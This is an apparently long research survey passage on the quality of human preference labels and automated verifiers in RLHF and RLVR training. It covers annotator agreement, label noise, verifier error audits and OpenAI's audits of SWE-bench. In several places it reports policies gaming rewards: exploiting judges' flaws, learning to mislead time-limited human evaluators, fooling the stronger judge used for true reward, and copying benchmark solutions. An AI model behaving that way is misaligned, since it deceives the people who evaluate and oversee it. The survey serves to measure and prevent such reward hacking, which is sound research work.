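Feedback can therefore be accurate on a benchmark and still train a policy badly. It also has to give clearly different scores to the answers the policy is likely to produce, suit that policy, and remain reliable when the policy produces new kinds of answers. In the Pythia experiment, the average of accuracy and reward variance predicted the gain in true reward better than either did alone, with a correlation of 0.94. That average still can't be used to detect errors in scoring answers the policy hasn't yet produced.

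Some less accurate judges may do well because they have these other strengths. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge that scores answers against a checklist of requirements and trains better policies than specialized reward models, even though it is less accurate on RewardBench. Scoring each requirement separately might make the judge harder to exploit or create clearer differences between answers, but we can't tell which from the benchmark result.

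Reward variance also makes it harder to treat feedback quality and training data quality as separate. Suppose better SFT examples raised the probability of answer C in the three-answer example from 0.01 to 0.20, with A and B at 0.40 each. The accurate reward model's variance would rise from 0.01 to 0.16, and the policy would learn from it much faster, even though the reward model's scores were unchanged.

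## How reliable human labels are and whether disagreement is error

Researchers rarely have an answer key for human preference labels, so they usually ask several people to judge the same pair of answers and measure how often the judgements match. A mismatch may mean that somebody made a mistake, or that two careful people wanted different things, in which case neither label is wrong.

### How often annotators agree

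Raw agreement is the chance that two annotators give the same label to a pair of answers. It overstates reliability, because people who guess also agree some of the time. Researchers therefore often report kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement that would occur if annotators assigned labels at random, using each label as often as they really do. Kappa is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. Cohen's kappa compares two particular annotators, while Fleiss' kappa covers a larger pool in which different people judge different items.

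Even experts disagree often. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, recruited 16 people with at least a master's degree to compare long research reports written by AI systems. Three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs. Any two agreed 71.4 percent of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8 percent of the pairs. With chance agreement at 50 percent, kappa is (0.714 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.428, which matches the Fleiss' kappa in the paper and is moderate agreement by a common convention.

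The choice of reports partly explains why agreement wasn't higher. The team removed reports with clear factual errors and kept only the two best for each question, because a pair with an obvious winner teaches a model little. Agreement also varied by topic, with a kappa of 0.503 for law and 0.476 for science and technology, but 0.371 for daily life and 0.348 for the arts.

People also disagree about ordinary chatbot answers. For *Diverging Preferences* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues obtained the individual votes behind two public datasets that had previously included only combined labels. In MultiPref, four annotators compared the answers in each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers inferred preferences from the differences between scores. They called a pair divergent if annotators favored different answers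 and at least one annotator had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39 percent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2 were divergent. Annotators had strong preferences in opposite directions in 11 percent of all pairs in MultiPref and 15 percent in HelpSteer2.

Weighted kappa, which penalizes each disagreement by the square of its size on the rating scale, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. Because of this weighting, the two figures aren't directly comparable with the 0.428 for research reports.

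### What agreement implies about accuracy

Agreement can be converted into accuracy with a few assumptions. Suppose that one answer in each pair is right, that every annotator picks it with the same probability q, and that annotators make their mistakes independently. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$P(\text{agree})=q^2+(1-q)^2$$

An agreement rate of 71.4 percent gives a q of about 0.83. The majority of three annotators is right with probability q³ + 3q²(1 − q), or about 92 percent. A unanimous vote is right 99 percent of the time, but a two-to-one vote is right only 83 percent of the time, the same as a single annotator. On these assumptions, about 8 percent of the majority labels are wrong, far below the 30 to 40 percent of flipped labels that reward models tolerated in the tests by Shen's team.

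The estimate depends heavily on all pairs being equally difficult. Suppose instead that 42.8 percent of pairs have an obvious winner that everyone sees, and that annotators guess on the rest. The agreement statistics would be exactly the same:

| | All pairs equally difficult | 42.8 percent obvious, the rest guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Two annotators agree | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| All three agree | 57.1% | 57.1% |
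| Majority of three is right | 92% | 71% |
| Majority of 25 is right | Over 99% | 71% |

In the last column, extra votes don't help because nobody can tell which answer is better in the hard pairs. Real pairs probably lie between the two cases, so 92 percent is an optimistic estimate.

The difference also affects how good a model trained on the labels could become. Lv, Zhou and colleagues trained a model to write scoring criteria for each research question. A judge that applied the criteria chose the same report as the experts' majority in 65.7 percent of new pairs. The researchers treat the experts' 71.4 percent agreement as a practical upper bound and conclude that most of the remaining errors come from ambiguous pairs. That limit is correct if annotators guess on the hard pairs. But if all pairs are equally difficult, a perfect judge would match the majority 92 percent of the time, so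 the model could still improve a lot.

These numbers can't be used to test the assumption that one answer is right. The formula stays the same if q stands for the share of experts who prefer the more popular report. Experts who make a mistake 17 percent of the time would produce 71.4 percent agreement, and so would experts who never make mistakes but include a 17 percent minority with different tastes. To tell these cases apart, researchers could ask annotators for their reasons, compare groups of annotators, or show the same person the same pair twice.

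### Estimates for individual annotators

Some annotators may be much more careful than others. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, estimated a reliability score for each one. They assume that every pair has a hidden true preference, which can be the first answer, the second answer or a tie. Each annotator j has a table of probabilities, where C_tk is the chance that j gives label k when the true preference is t. The probability of all the votes on pair i is then

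$$P(\text{votes on } i)=\sum_t \pi_t \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_{ij}}$$

where π_t is the share of pairs with true preference t, and y_ij is annotator j's vote. The method alternates between two steps. It infers the likely true preference for each pair, giving more weight to annotators who seem accurate, and then uses those inferred preferences to update each annotator's table. An annotator's reliability is the average of the three probabilities of giving the correct label.

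Average reliability was 0.646 for the 227 annotators of MultiPref and 0.617 for HelpSteer2, where scores ranged from 0.479 to 0.699. The HelpSteer2 figures are less certain because the dataset doesn't identify its annotators. The researchers treated the first vote in every record as coming from one person, the second vote as coming from another, and so on.

These scores aren't directly comparable to the much higher 0.83 for the research reports because they use a different scale. With three possible labels, guessing gives a reliability of 0.33. An annotator who always recognized the better answer but never called a tie would score only 0.67. Missed ties may account for much of the apparent unreliability, since the method classified 29 percent of MultiPref pairs as ties, while simply combining the votes gave 12 percent.

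The method also can't distinguish carelessness from unusual taste. Suppose most annotators like detailed answers and one consistently prefers short ones. That person's votes will often differ from the inferred true preferences, so the method will give that person a low reliability score and their votes less weight. Huang, Zong and colleagues say the hidden preference is a statistical summary and need not be the only correct answer, but a reliability score based on it still measures closeness to the consensus.

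### Noise estimates for whole datasets

Most preference datasets contain only one label per pair, so researchers can't calculate how often annotators agree. Pan and colleagues instead estimated noise as the share of examples flagged by Cleanlab, a program that looks for likely labeling mistakes. Cleanlab generally flags an example when a model that hasn't trained on it confidently predicts a different label.

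| Dataset | Who gave the labels | Estimated noise |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

The last two figures probably overstate the number of mistakes. SHP comes from votes on Reddit replies, which depend on jokes, timing and other things that a model can't easily predict from the text. An estimate near 50 percent could mean that the model was almost guessing, whatever the quality of the labels. The HH-RLHF figure may have a further problem, because the researchers seem to have labeled each answer separately as good or bad. They counted 321,600 samples, about twice the number of comparisons in the dataset. But a labeler who chose an answer only judged it better than one alternative. The rejected answer to an easy question may be better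 than the chosen answer to a hard one, and the labels would then be inconsistent for a model that is given each answer separately.

Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, examined HH-RLHF with both models and people. They used eight leading reward models to pick the better answer in each pair, and counted how many picks matched the original label. None matched for 7.1 percent of pairs, and only one to three matched for another 18.7 percent. This puts about a quarter of the labels in doubt, close to the 29 percent that GPT-4 disagreed with when Liu's team cleaned the same dataset. All eight models matched the label for 42.4 percent of pairs about helpfulness, but only 22.3 percent of pairs about harmlessness.

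Reward models can share errors, so the researchers also had three people judge 40 pairs from each of four groups, sorted by how many reward models supported the label. Unlike the original labelers, these annotators could mark both answers as good or both as bad. They often marked both answers to a harmlessness prompt as bad. The original labelers had to choose one anyway, and it is unclear what the correct label for such a pair would be.

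The team then looked for the causes of unreliable labels. In the group where no reward model supported the label, they attributed 64 percent of the cases that most of the new annotators also rejected to clear mistakes. In one pair from this group, a user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas. The chosen answer suggested talking to the dog and letting it say what it needed, while the rejected answer suggested a bed and toys.

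When the new annotators disagreed with one another, the causes were very different. Only 2 percent of cases were clear mistakes. In 37 percent the annotators differed in how strict they were about what counts as a good answer, in 29 percent they used different criteria, and in 28 percent the question was a matter of taste. The sample is small, but it suggests that looking for disagreement between people is a poor way to find mistakes, since people usually agree about an obvious mistake once they look at it again.

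If the 64 percent figure holds for the whole dataset, clear mistakes in the group with no support from the reward models make up at most 4.6 percent of all labels. The other groups will contain some clear mistakes too, but much of the doubtful quarter may consist of pairs on which reasonable people would disagree.

### Disagreement as information

*Diverging Preferences* makes the strongest case that disagreement reflects real differences between people. Zhang, Wang and colleagues read 100 divergent pairs from each dataset and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories. The table shows the most common categories. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100 percent.

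| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Artistic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Researchers conclude that factors such as ambiguous requests and differences in answer length, rather than annotators' mistakes, influence more than 75 percent of disagreements between annotators. For example, one user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer was 356 words long and the other 53, and either could be what the user wanted. Another user told the model to pretend to be a database server. One answer described the server, while the other acted like one.

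That figure is less reliable than it looks, because none of the ten categories covers an annotator who misread the prompt or voted carelessly. The "errors" category covers flaws in the answers that some annotators may have missed. If two answers differ in length and the votes conflict, length is a plausible cause, but a careless vote would produce the same conflict. When three of the researchers classified 50 more disagreements from each dataset, they agreed moderately on the causes, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58.

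Differences in expertise could also explain some disagreement. Each pair in MultiPref has votes from two ordinary crowdworkers and two screened experts. In the preprint *Whose Gold?*, independent researcher Jha (2026) looked at the 2,885 pairs where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The groups gave different labels to 23.6 percent of these pairs and chose opposite winners in 9.2 percent. Since each group was unanimous, the conflict might suggest that experts and crowdworkers have different standards.

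But chance could produce about as many reversals. Suppose that all four annotators are interchangeable and each is right with probability 0.83. When both groups are unanimous, they choose opposite winners in

$$\frac{2q^2(1-q)^2}{\big(q^2+(1-q)^2\big)^2}\approx 8\%$$

of pairs. If 42.8 percent of pairs are obvious and annotators guess on the rest, the figure is 12.5 percent. The comparison is rough because MultiPref also allows ties. Its experts disagreed with each other on 50.1 percent of all pairs, so there was plenty of disagreement within a single group. The two groups also ranked the six models in MultiPref in the same order, as one would expect if most of the conflicts were random and canceled out.

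Jha has somewhat better evidence of a real difference. Three language-model judges agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. If the groups were interchangeable, a judge should agree with both equally often. Those figures cover only the pairs where a judge gave the same verdict in both orders of presentation. In Jha's planned main analysis, the gap was 2.2 to 4.3 points, and for two of the judges the margin of error included zero.

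Labels can also depart from the official goal because people judge something else. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) checked human labels for a simulated robot hand that manipulates a pen. Labelers compared short recordings, which the task's programmed reward also ranks. Sixty percent of the labels in one dataset and 55 percent in another contradicted that ranking. The researchers call the labels exceptionally noisy.

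Random noise doesn't fully explain these figures, since people who guessed would contradict the reward only half the time. Unless the datasets are so small that 60 percent could be due to chance, the labelers must have favored something that the reward penalizes, such as smoother movement, or been unable to tell from a short clip whether the hand was making progress. Policies trained on these labels still performed fairly well, but they were also trained to imitate the recorded behavior, so the labels may not be the reason. Robot control is very different from judging text, but it has an independent reward, which conversation lacks, and comparing the labels with that reward shows that they measure different things.

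### What happens to disagreement in training

A reward model can represent disagreement in principle. If 83 percent of people prefer one answer, a Bradley–Terry model that fits all their votes scores that answer about 1.6 points higher, and if people split evenly, it scores the two answers the same. A developer who trains only on majority labels loses this information, because a three-to-two vote then counts the same as a unanimous one.

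Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained reward models with 8 billion parameters on either the majority labels or every individual vote. Both kinds favored one answer about as strongly when annotators disagreed as when they agreed, so keeping all the votes wasn't enough to capture the disagreement. When most annotators had called a MultiPref pair a tie, a reward model trained on majority labels still gave one answer a 66 percent chance of winning, compared with 79 percent for pairs with a clear preference.

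RL would remove most of the disagreement even if the reward model captured it perfectly. In the exact solution of the RLHF objective with β at 0.1, a reward lead of 1.6 points multiplies the odds of the more popular answer by several million, so the optimal policy would almost never give the answer that 17 percent of people prefer. It would keep the 83–17 split only if β were 1 and the reference model gave both answers equally often.

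Whether this matters depends on why the labelers disagree. If the 17 percent made mistakes, the policy has learned to ignore those mistakes, as the developer wanted. If they have different tastes, the policy has learned to serve only the majority, and a minority that wants short answers will get long ones every time. Checking the labels further can't prevent this, because they are correct for the people who gave them. The developer has to decide whose preferences the policy should follow, or train it to ask what the user wants.

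### Mistakes that annotators share

Agreement statistics also make labels look more reliable when annotators make the same mistake, because those annotators agree with each other.

Length is one likely source of shared bias. *Diverging Preferences* cites Singhal and Durrett (2023), who found that annotators tend to favor longer answers. Annotators can share this tendency despite their many disagreements about length. If 65 percent of them prefer the longer answer, for example, they will often disagree, but a reward model will still learn to score longer answers higher.

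Annotators may also prefer answers that agree with them, as users probably did in the ratings used for the GPT-4o update. They can also favor confident answers, since a person who can't check an answer has to rely on how convincing it sounds. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) found that RLHF on difficult questions and programming tasks taught a model to convince human evaluators with limited time, but didn't make it better at the tasks. The evaluators approved more of its wrong answers than they had before the training.

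Plesner's team later saw a similar pattern with their small language-model judge. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* argues that shared working conditions may also lead raters to make the same mistakes.

Averaging votes from more annotators doesn't remove a mistake they share. Suppose 80 percent of answer pairs are ordinary, and each annotator picks the better answer in 90 percent of them. In the other 20 percent, the worse answer is longer and sounds more confident, and each annotator picks the better one only 20 percent of the time.

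| | Ordinary pairs | Misleading pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator is right | 90% | 20% | 76% |
| Majority of three is right | 97% | 10% | 80% |
| Two annotators agree | 82% | 68% | 79% |

The majority of three annotators is right 80 percent of the time, and adding more annotators cannot raise that figure. Calculating from the 79 percent agreement rate alone would misleadingly suggest that each annotator is right 88 percent of the time and the majority 96 percent. Voting corrects most of the scattered mistakes in ordinary pairs but makes the labels on misleading pairs worse.

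The remaining mistakes are the most harmful kind for RL. A majority vote of three annotators picks the confident wrong answer in 90 percent of misleading pairs, compared with 80 percent for a single annotator. Egashira's team found that policies exploited a verifier's error more fully when the verifier made it more consistently. If the same holds for reward models, collecting more votes from the same kind of annotator could make a shared bias easier for the policy to exploit, even as average label accuracy improves.

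## How feedback quality is measured

A verifier's results are easier to audit than preference labels. People may never agree on which of two answers is better, but someone with enough time can usually tell whether a solution or a program is correct. An audit compares a sample of the verifier's results with judgements that the developer trusts more.

### An audit of 200 verdicts

The developer first samples answers from the policy about to be trained, because a verifier's error rates depend on which policy produced the answers. Each answer should come from a different prompt, because verifier errors on the same prompt can be correlated. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of groups of eight rollouts per prompt in which verifier failures had a within-group correlation of 0.53. At that correlation, 200 verdicts on 25 prompts are about as informative as 42 verdicts on separate prompts.

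Next, experts or a stronger model judge the same answers without seeing the verdicts. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o label 8,000 answers to mathematics problems. Two people labeled 1,000 examples to check GPT-4o, and its agreement with them had a kappa of 0.93. But GPT-4o and the two people only compared answers with the stored reference, so this method can't detect a wrong reference. Auditing the whole reward requires solving the problem again or checking the reference separately.

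Suppose that the 200 judgements come out as follows:

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 102 | 18 | 120 |
| Bad answer | 4 | 76 | 80 |

The verifier rejects 18 of 120 correct answers, a false-negative rate of 15 percent, and accepts 4 of 80 incorrect ones, a false-positive rate of 5 percent. That gives a J of 0.80 and an accuracy of 89 percent. A verifier that accepted 18 incorrect answers and rejected 4 correct ones would have the same accuracy, but its false-positive rate would be 22.5 percent, which could make it much more dangerous in training. The two error rates therefore need to be reported separately.

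With so few errors, each rate is uncertain. The Wilson interval, which works better for small counts than the usual plus-or-minus formula, gives a 95 percent range for a rate p̂ measured on n answers:

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96$$

The false-positive rate could be from 2.0 to 12.2 percent, and the false-negative rate from 9.7 to 22.5 percent. J is 0.80, plus or minus about 0.08. Halving these ranges would take roughly four times as many verdicts.

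Mistakes by the trusted judge also matter most when errors are rare. If the judge wrongly calls 2 percent of good answers bad, about two of the 102 correct acceptances will look like false positives, and the audit found only four. A second judge should therefore review the 22 mismatches and some of the verdicts that matched, because reviewing mismatches alone can only lower the measured error rates.

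A random sample will usually miss a rare exploit. If one answer in 1,000 contains an exploit that the verifier always accepts, a sample of 200 answers has only an 18 percent chance of including at least one. Developers therefore also need to test a verifier with answers designed to fool it.

### Error rates of real verifiers

The first two rows of the table come from Huang and colleagues, who tested three rule-based checkers on answers from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. Gupta and Joshi collected the figures in the other rows from several studies. The studies used different answers and trusted judges, so small differences between rows mean little.

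| Feedback source | Bad answers accepted | Good answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checkers, mathematics | Few (precision about 99% or higher) | 7–14% on average |
| Rule-based checkers, science | Few (precision 98% or higher) | 42–65% |
| Rule-based checker, MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% |
| Language-model judge, MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics | 2.0% | 39.2% |
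| Weak rubric judge, medicine | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| Weak rubric judge, science | 19.8% | 4.4% |

Rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, and how often they do this depends partly on their settings. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit in which four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent of the same correct rewrites of reference answers.

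Some published figures can be mistaken for error rates. Precision, for example, is the share of accepted answers that are good. If 80 percent of answers are good and a checker accepts 88 percent of those, 99 percent precision corresponds to a false-positive rate of 3.6 percent. Gupta and Joshi also cite an audit of 226,000 rejected answers, of which 38.5 percent were correct. If the checker never accepted a bad answer, that share would correspond to a false-negative rate of 16 percent for a policy that solves 80 percent of problems, and 63 percent for one that solves half.

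Unit tests tend to err in the other direction, accepting wrong programs, because a small suite can't cover everything a program should do. According to Gupta and Joshi, models' scores fell by up to 19 to 29 percent when the tests for HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, were expanded 80-fold. The original tests of MBPP, a similar set, accepted 15.3 percent of a base model's programs that a larger suite rejected. On inspection, only about half of these programs were actually wrong, so the larger suite wasn't fully reliable either.

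Language-model judges also lean toward accepting answers, though AceMath-7B-RM has a low false-positive rate. That rate was measured on wrong answers that researchers made by corrupting correct ones, which may be easier to spot than a policy's own mistakes.

A judge can have serious weaknesses that its ordinary error rate doesn't show. Some judges respond to the form of an answer, or to a claim that it is correct, instead of checking the answer itself. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers gave judges responses that contained no solution. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6 percent of them, GPT-4o 14.6 percent and OpenAI's o1 6.0 percent.

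Huang and colleagues tested 13 kinds of misleading answer on 471 mathematics problems. A small judge accepted one kind 77.9 percent of the time. Larger judges generally did better, but a 72-billion-parameter model specialized in mathematics accepted 12.0 percent of the misleading answers on average, compared with 1.2 percent for a general model of the same size. These tests measure which flaws a policy could exploit, and a policy may not find all of them. A policy trained with one vulnerable judge showed no visible reward hacking, and the researchers suspect it was too weak to find the judge's flaws.

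Rubric judges, which score an answer against a list of criteria, are harder to audit because the judgements used to check them are less reliable. The figures in the table treat a panel of leading models as correct, so a mistake that the panel shares with the judge doesn't count as an error. Gupta and Joshi cite another study in which the errors of nine leading models overlapped so much that their votes were worth about two independent ones. The list of criteria can also be wrong. In one experiment with a strong judge, other judges that didn't use the rubric preferred the untrained model's answers to the trained model's on 78.4 percent of prompts.

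### OpenAI's audits of two coding benchmarks

OpenAI has audited two popular benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. In each task, a model must change a real software project, and hidden tests check the result. Developers use these benchmarks to compare finished models, but the hidden tests resemble the test suites used in training.

Each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified had passed a review by three experts. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes a second audit, of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4 percent of the audited tasks. In 35.5 percent of the audited tasks, the tests required specific implementation details. One test imported a function by a name that was not in the task description,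 so correct programs that used another name failed. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

The 59.4 percent covers only the tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose because o3 often failed them. OpenAI found 82 flawed tasks, or at least 16 percent of the benchmark's 500. Because of this selection, the audit was much better at finding tests that reject correct programs than tests that accept faulty ones, which are more likely to belong to tasks o3 appeared to solve. Gupta and Joshi cite a separate study in which, for 28.5 percent of sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks, an automated attacker found a program known to be wrong that passed the tests.

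OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher then judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4 percent of the benchmark. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1 percent. OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation. The true share could be higher, because the 445 unflagged tasks didn't get the deeper review.

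The two reviews differed most on tests that let incomplete work pass. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4 percent of all tasks, compared with 4.1 percent in the agent review. In training, such tests would reward unfinished programs.

Even a sound test can reward the wrong behavior. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

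### Why one audit before training can mislead

Systematic error rates shift, sometimes greatly, as the policy's answers change. Suppose a judge accepts 2 percent of careless wrong answers and 60 percent of well-argued wrong ones. If 5 percent of the policy's wrong answers are well argued before training, the false-positive rate is about 5 percent. If training raises that share to 60 percent, the false-positive rate rises to about 37 percent.

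Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models solve problems and judge the solutions without a reference answer. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B's false-positive rate, the share of wrong solutions it accepted, was 32 percent for solutions from Llama-3.1-8B and 83 percent for those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems that every model got wrong at least once, so a different choice of problems doesn't explain the gap. Weaker models more often contradicted themselves or made other obvious errors, while stronger ones tended to reason consistently from an early mistake.

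Zhou's team measured this outside RL, using separate models rather than tracking one policy as it improved. Their judges also had no reference answer, and a verifier with a sound reference may change much less. Gupta and Joshi still call it a hypothesis that such verifiers get worse during training.

Some evidence comes from training itself. Gupta and Joshi report a run that rewarded the policy for matching its own most common answer. Reward accuracy fell from about 80 to 48 percent within about 260 steps, while the training reward kept rising. In another run, a weak judge scored medical answers against rubrics, and the share of mistakes among the criteria it newly counted as met rose from 39 to 65 percent. But false positives from the weak MBPP tests didn't become more common over 800 steps.

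Some measures of a verifier, such as precision, can also improve when the policy improves, even if the verifier stays the same. With the error rates from the worked audit, precision is 81 percent when the policy solves 20 percent of problems and 99 percent when it solves 80 percent. This is another reason Plesner and colleagues can't compare their two judges directly, since each scored only its own policy's answers. Giving both judges the same saved answers from several stages of training would allow a fair comparison.

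### What to track during a run

The most direct check is to measure the true reward on a sample and compare it with the training reward. At each checkpoint, Huang and colleagues sampled 1,000 training prompts, generated answers and had GPT-4o score them to estimate the true reward. When a judge fine-tuned to verify mathematics answers supplied the training reward, the two rewards stayed close until about step 450, when the training reward jumped. The true reward later fell steeply. On science questions, the gap opened after about 200 steps and reached roughly 0.2. If one verdict in ten is wrong, a sample of 1,000 measures the gap to within about 0.02, so a gap of 0.2 is far too large to be due to chance.

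A small gap doesn't prove that the verifier is accurate, because the two kinds of error can cancel out. If p is the share of answers that are good, the expected gap is

$$\mathbb{E}[r-r^*]=\text{FPR}\,(1-p)-\text{FNR}\,p$$

In the worked audit, the verifier accepted 53 percent of answers although 60 percent were good, a gap of −0.07. The same error rates would give a gap of zero for a policy that solves 25 percent of problems. If the rates stay constant and the policy improves, the training reward should fall further below the true reward. If the gap instead shrinks or becomes positive, the verifier may be accepting more bad answers, or the policy may have learned to write good answers in a form the verifier accepts. The developer needs both error rates to distinguish these cases.

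The false-negative rate can be estimated without rechecking every rejected answer. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) send a random share of a rule-based checker's rejections to a small language model. Suppose the checker accepts 530 of 1,000 answers and the model rechecks 47 of the 470 rejections. If the model finds nine good answers, there are probably about 90 among all the rejections, and the false-negative rate is 90/(530 + 90), or about 15 percent. The method assumes that every accepted answer is good, so it suits strict rules and can't reveal reward hacking.

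Gupta and Joshi propose a list of what every RLVR study should report. These are its main items:

| What to report | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|
| True reward on a sample, beside the training reward | The policy gains reward without getting better |
| Both error rates on the policy's own answers, at the start and end of training | The verifier's errors change as the policy does |
| Runs with random rewards and with rewards for format alone | Most of the gain doesn't depend on correct verdicts |
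| Results for several model families | The effect is peculiar to one family |
| Scores on problems newer than the model | The model has memorized the test |

The survey shows why tests need several model families, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model. Tests also need newer problems, because OpenAI found in its audit that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of some SWE-bench Verified tasks or their solutions. Gupta and Joshi also ask for repeated runs, and for final scores as well as the best ones, since a policy that collapses late can still have a high peak score.

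The trusted judge needs checking during the run too. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which policies trained with reasoning judges learned to write answers that also fooled the stronger judge used to measure true reward. Both judges' rewards can then rise while the answers get no better. People should check some of the answers from late in the run, especially those with the highest scores.

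### How this differs from auditing data

Many data faults, such as a prompt with no answer or a mistake in an example solution, stay the same throughout training, so the developer can look for them and correct them once. The database items that Zhu and Kang corrected, for example, remain correct for any policy. Prompt difficulty is an exception because it depends on the policy. The results of a verifier audit also depend on the policy, and apply only while its answers resemble those sampled for the audit.

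Data audits can take more work per item. OpenAI's engineers made at least 828 individual reviews for SWE-bench Verified and 1,430 for SWE-bench Pro. Errors are also harder to define in data than in verdicts, which are either right or wrong. A dataset can contain only sound prompts and correct solutions and still be too easy or too repetitive to teach the policy much. False-positive and false-negative rates don't measure this, so researchers usually rate the items or train a model on them and measure the result.

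Many faults in coding tasks require both kinds of audit. OpenAI lists four main faults for SWE-bench Pro: incomplete prompts, misleading prompts, tests that are too strict and tests that are too lenient. When a test requires a function name that the prompt never gives, a developer can add the name to the prompt or remove the requirement from the test. The engineers were more likely than the agents to give one task several labels, so the 249 broken tasks don't divide neatly into bad data and bad feedback.

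## How feedback is improved and what it costs

After an audit finds errors in the feedback, a developer can change how people produce the labels, clean the labels afterward, adjust the training update, or repair the verifier. These methods work on some kinds of error and fail on others. Gupta and Joshi found that researchers had tested almost every remedy for verifier errors against only one kind of error.

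### Collecting better preference labels

*Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook, puts the price of a small contract with a labeling company at about $500,000. The buyer and the company first agree on detailed instructions that set priorities and cover difficult cases. The labels then arrive in weekly batches over about six weeks. The buyer usually discards more of the early batches than of the later ones, and hopes that the data is visibly improving the model by the fourth or fifth week.

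Yeh's team found that annotators often disagreed because they differed in strictness or used different criteria. Written instructions can settle both kinds of disagreement, but they can settle differences in taste only by favoring one preference over another. Instructions also tend to miss biases such as a liking for flattery because, Lambert says, buyers often don't think to include them in their written criteria. He asks whether the person who wrote a prompt should also judge the answers, since that person may prefer answers that agree with them.

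Another approach is to make annotators look more closely. For NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) had three to five people judge each pair of answers. The annotators scored both answers from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then chose the better answer, said how much better it was, and explained why. The team kept the three most similar judgements of each pair and dropped the pair if those three still differed widely or averaged to a tie. This removed roughly 30 percent of the pairs and left 7,118.

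Keeping only the three most similar votes raised weighted kappa from 0.489 to 0.878, but some of that increase came from the selection itself. If five people chose between two answers by flipping coins, at least three would always match, so the votes kept would agree perfectly. The filter helps with scattered mistakes because a careless vote often differs from the others. It also removes sincere minority opinions, and it can't detect a mistake that most annotators share.

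A 70-billion-parameter reward model trained on all five separate scores reached 92.4 on RewardBench, compared with 93.0 for one trained on helpfulness alone. A model trained first on helpfulness and then on the preferences, with more weight on strong ones, reached 93.7, compared with 92.7 without the helpfulness stage. The written explanations didn't help directly, since a model that learned to write them before naming a winner scored 88.1, compared with 90.0 for one that only named the winner. Lambert lists HelpSteer3-Preference as a successor, and says that no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

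### Checking and paying annotators

Companies usually monitor annotators by comparing their labels with an expert's. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *How Humans Help LLMs* that this works poorly for preferences, because a careful annotator may have different tastes from the expert. They propose measuring how consistent annotators are with themselves. In their model, an annotator judges some pairs carefully and labels the rest at random, so the method targets random errors.

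Showing annotators some pairs twice can reveal who is more careful with far fewer comparisons than checking them against an expert. Suppose two careful people agree on 73 percent of pairs, and a careful person always gives the same answer to the same pair. One annotator takes care over 90 percent of pairs and another over 60 percent, and both guess on the rest. They will match a careful expert about 71 and 64 percent of the time, and repeat their own answers about 90 and 68 percent of the time. Telling them apart with a 5 percent chance of error takes about 500 comparisons with the expert, but only about 30 repeated pairs. Real people change their minds, so the real advantage would be smaller. An annotator who always picked the longer answer would also pass this test perfectly, because their answers would never change.

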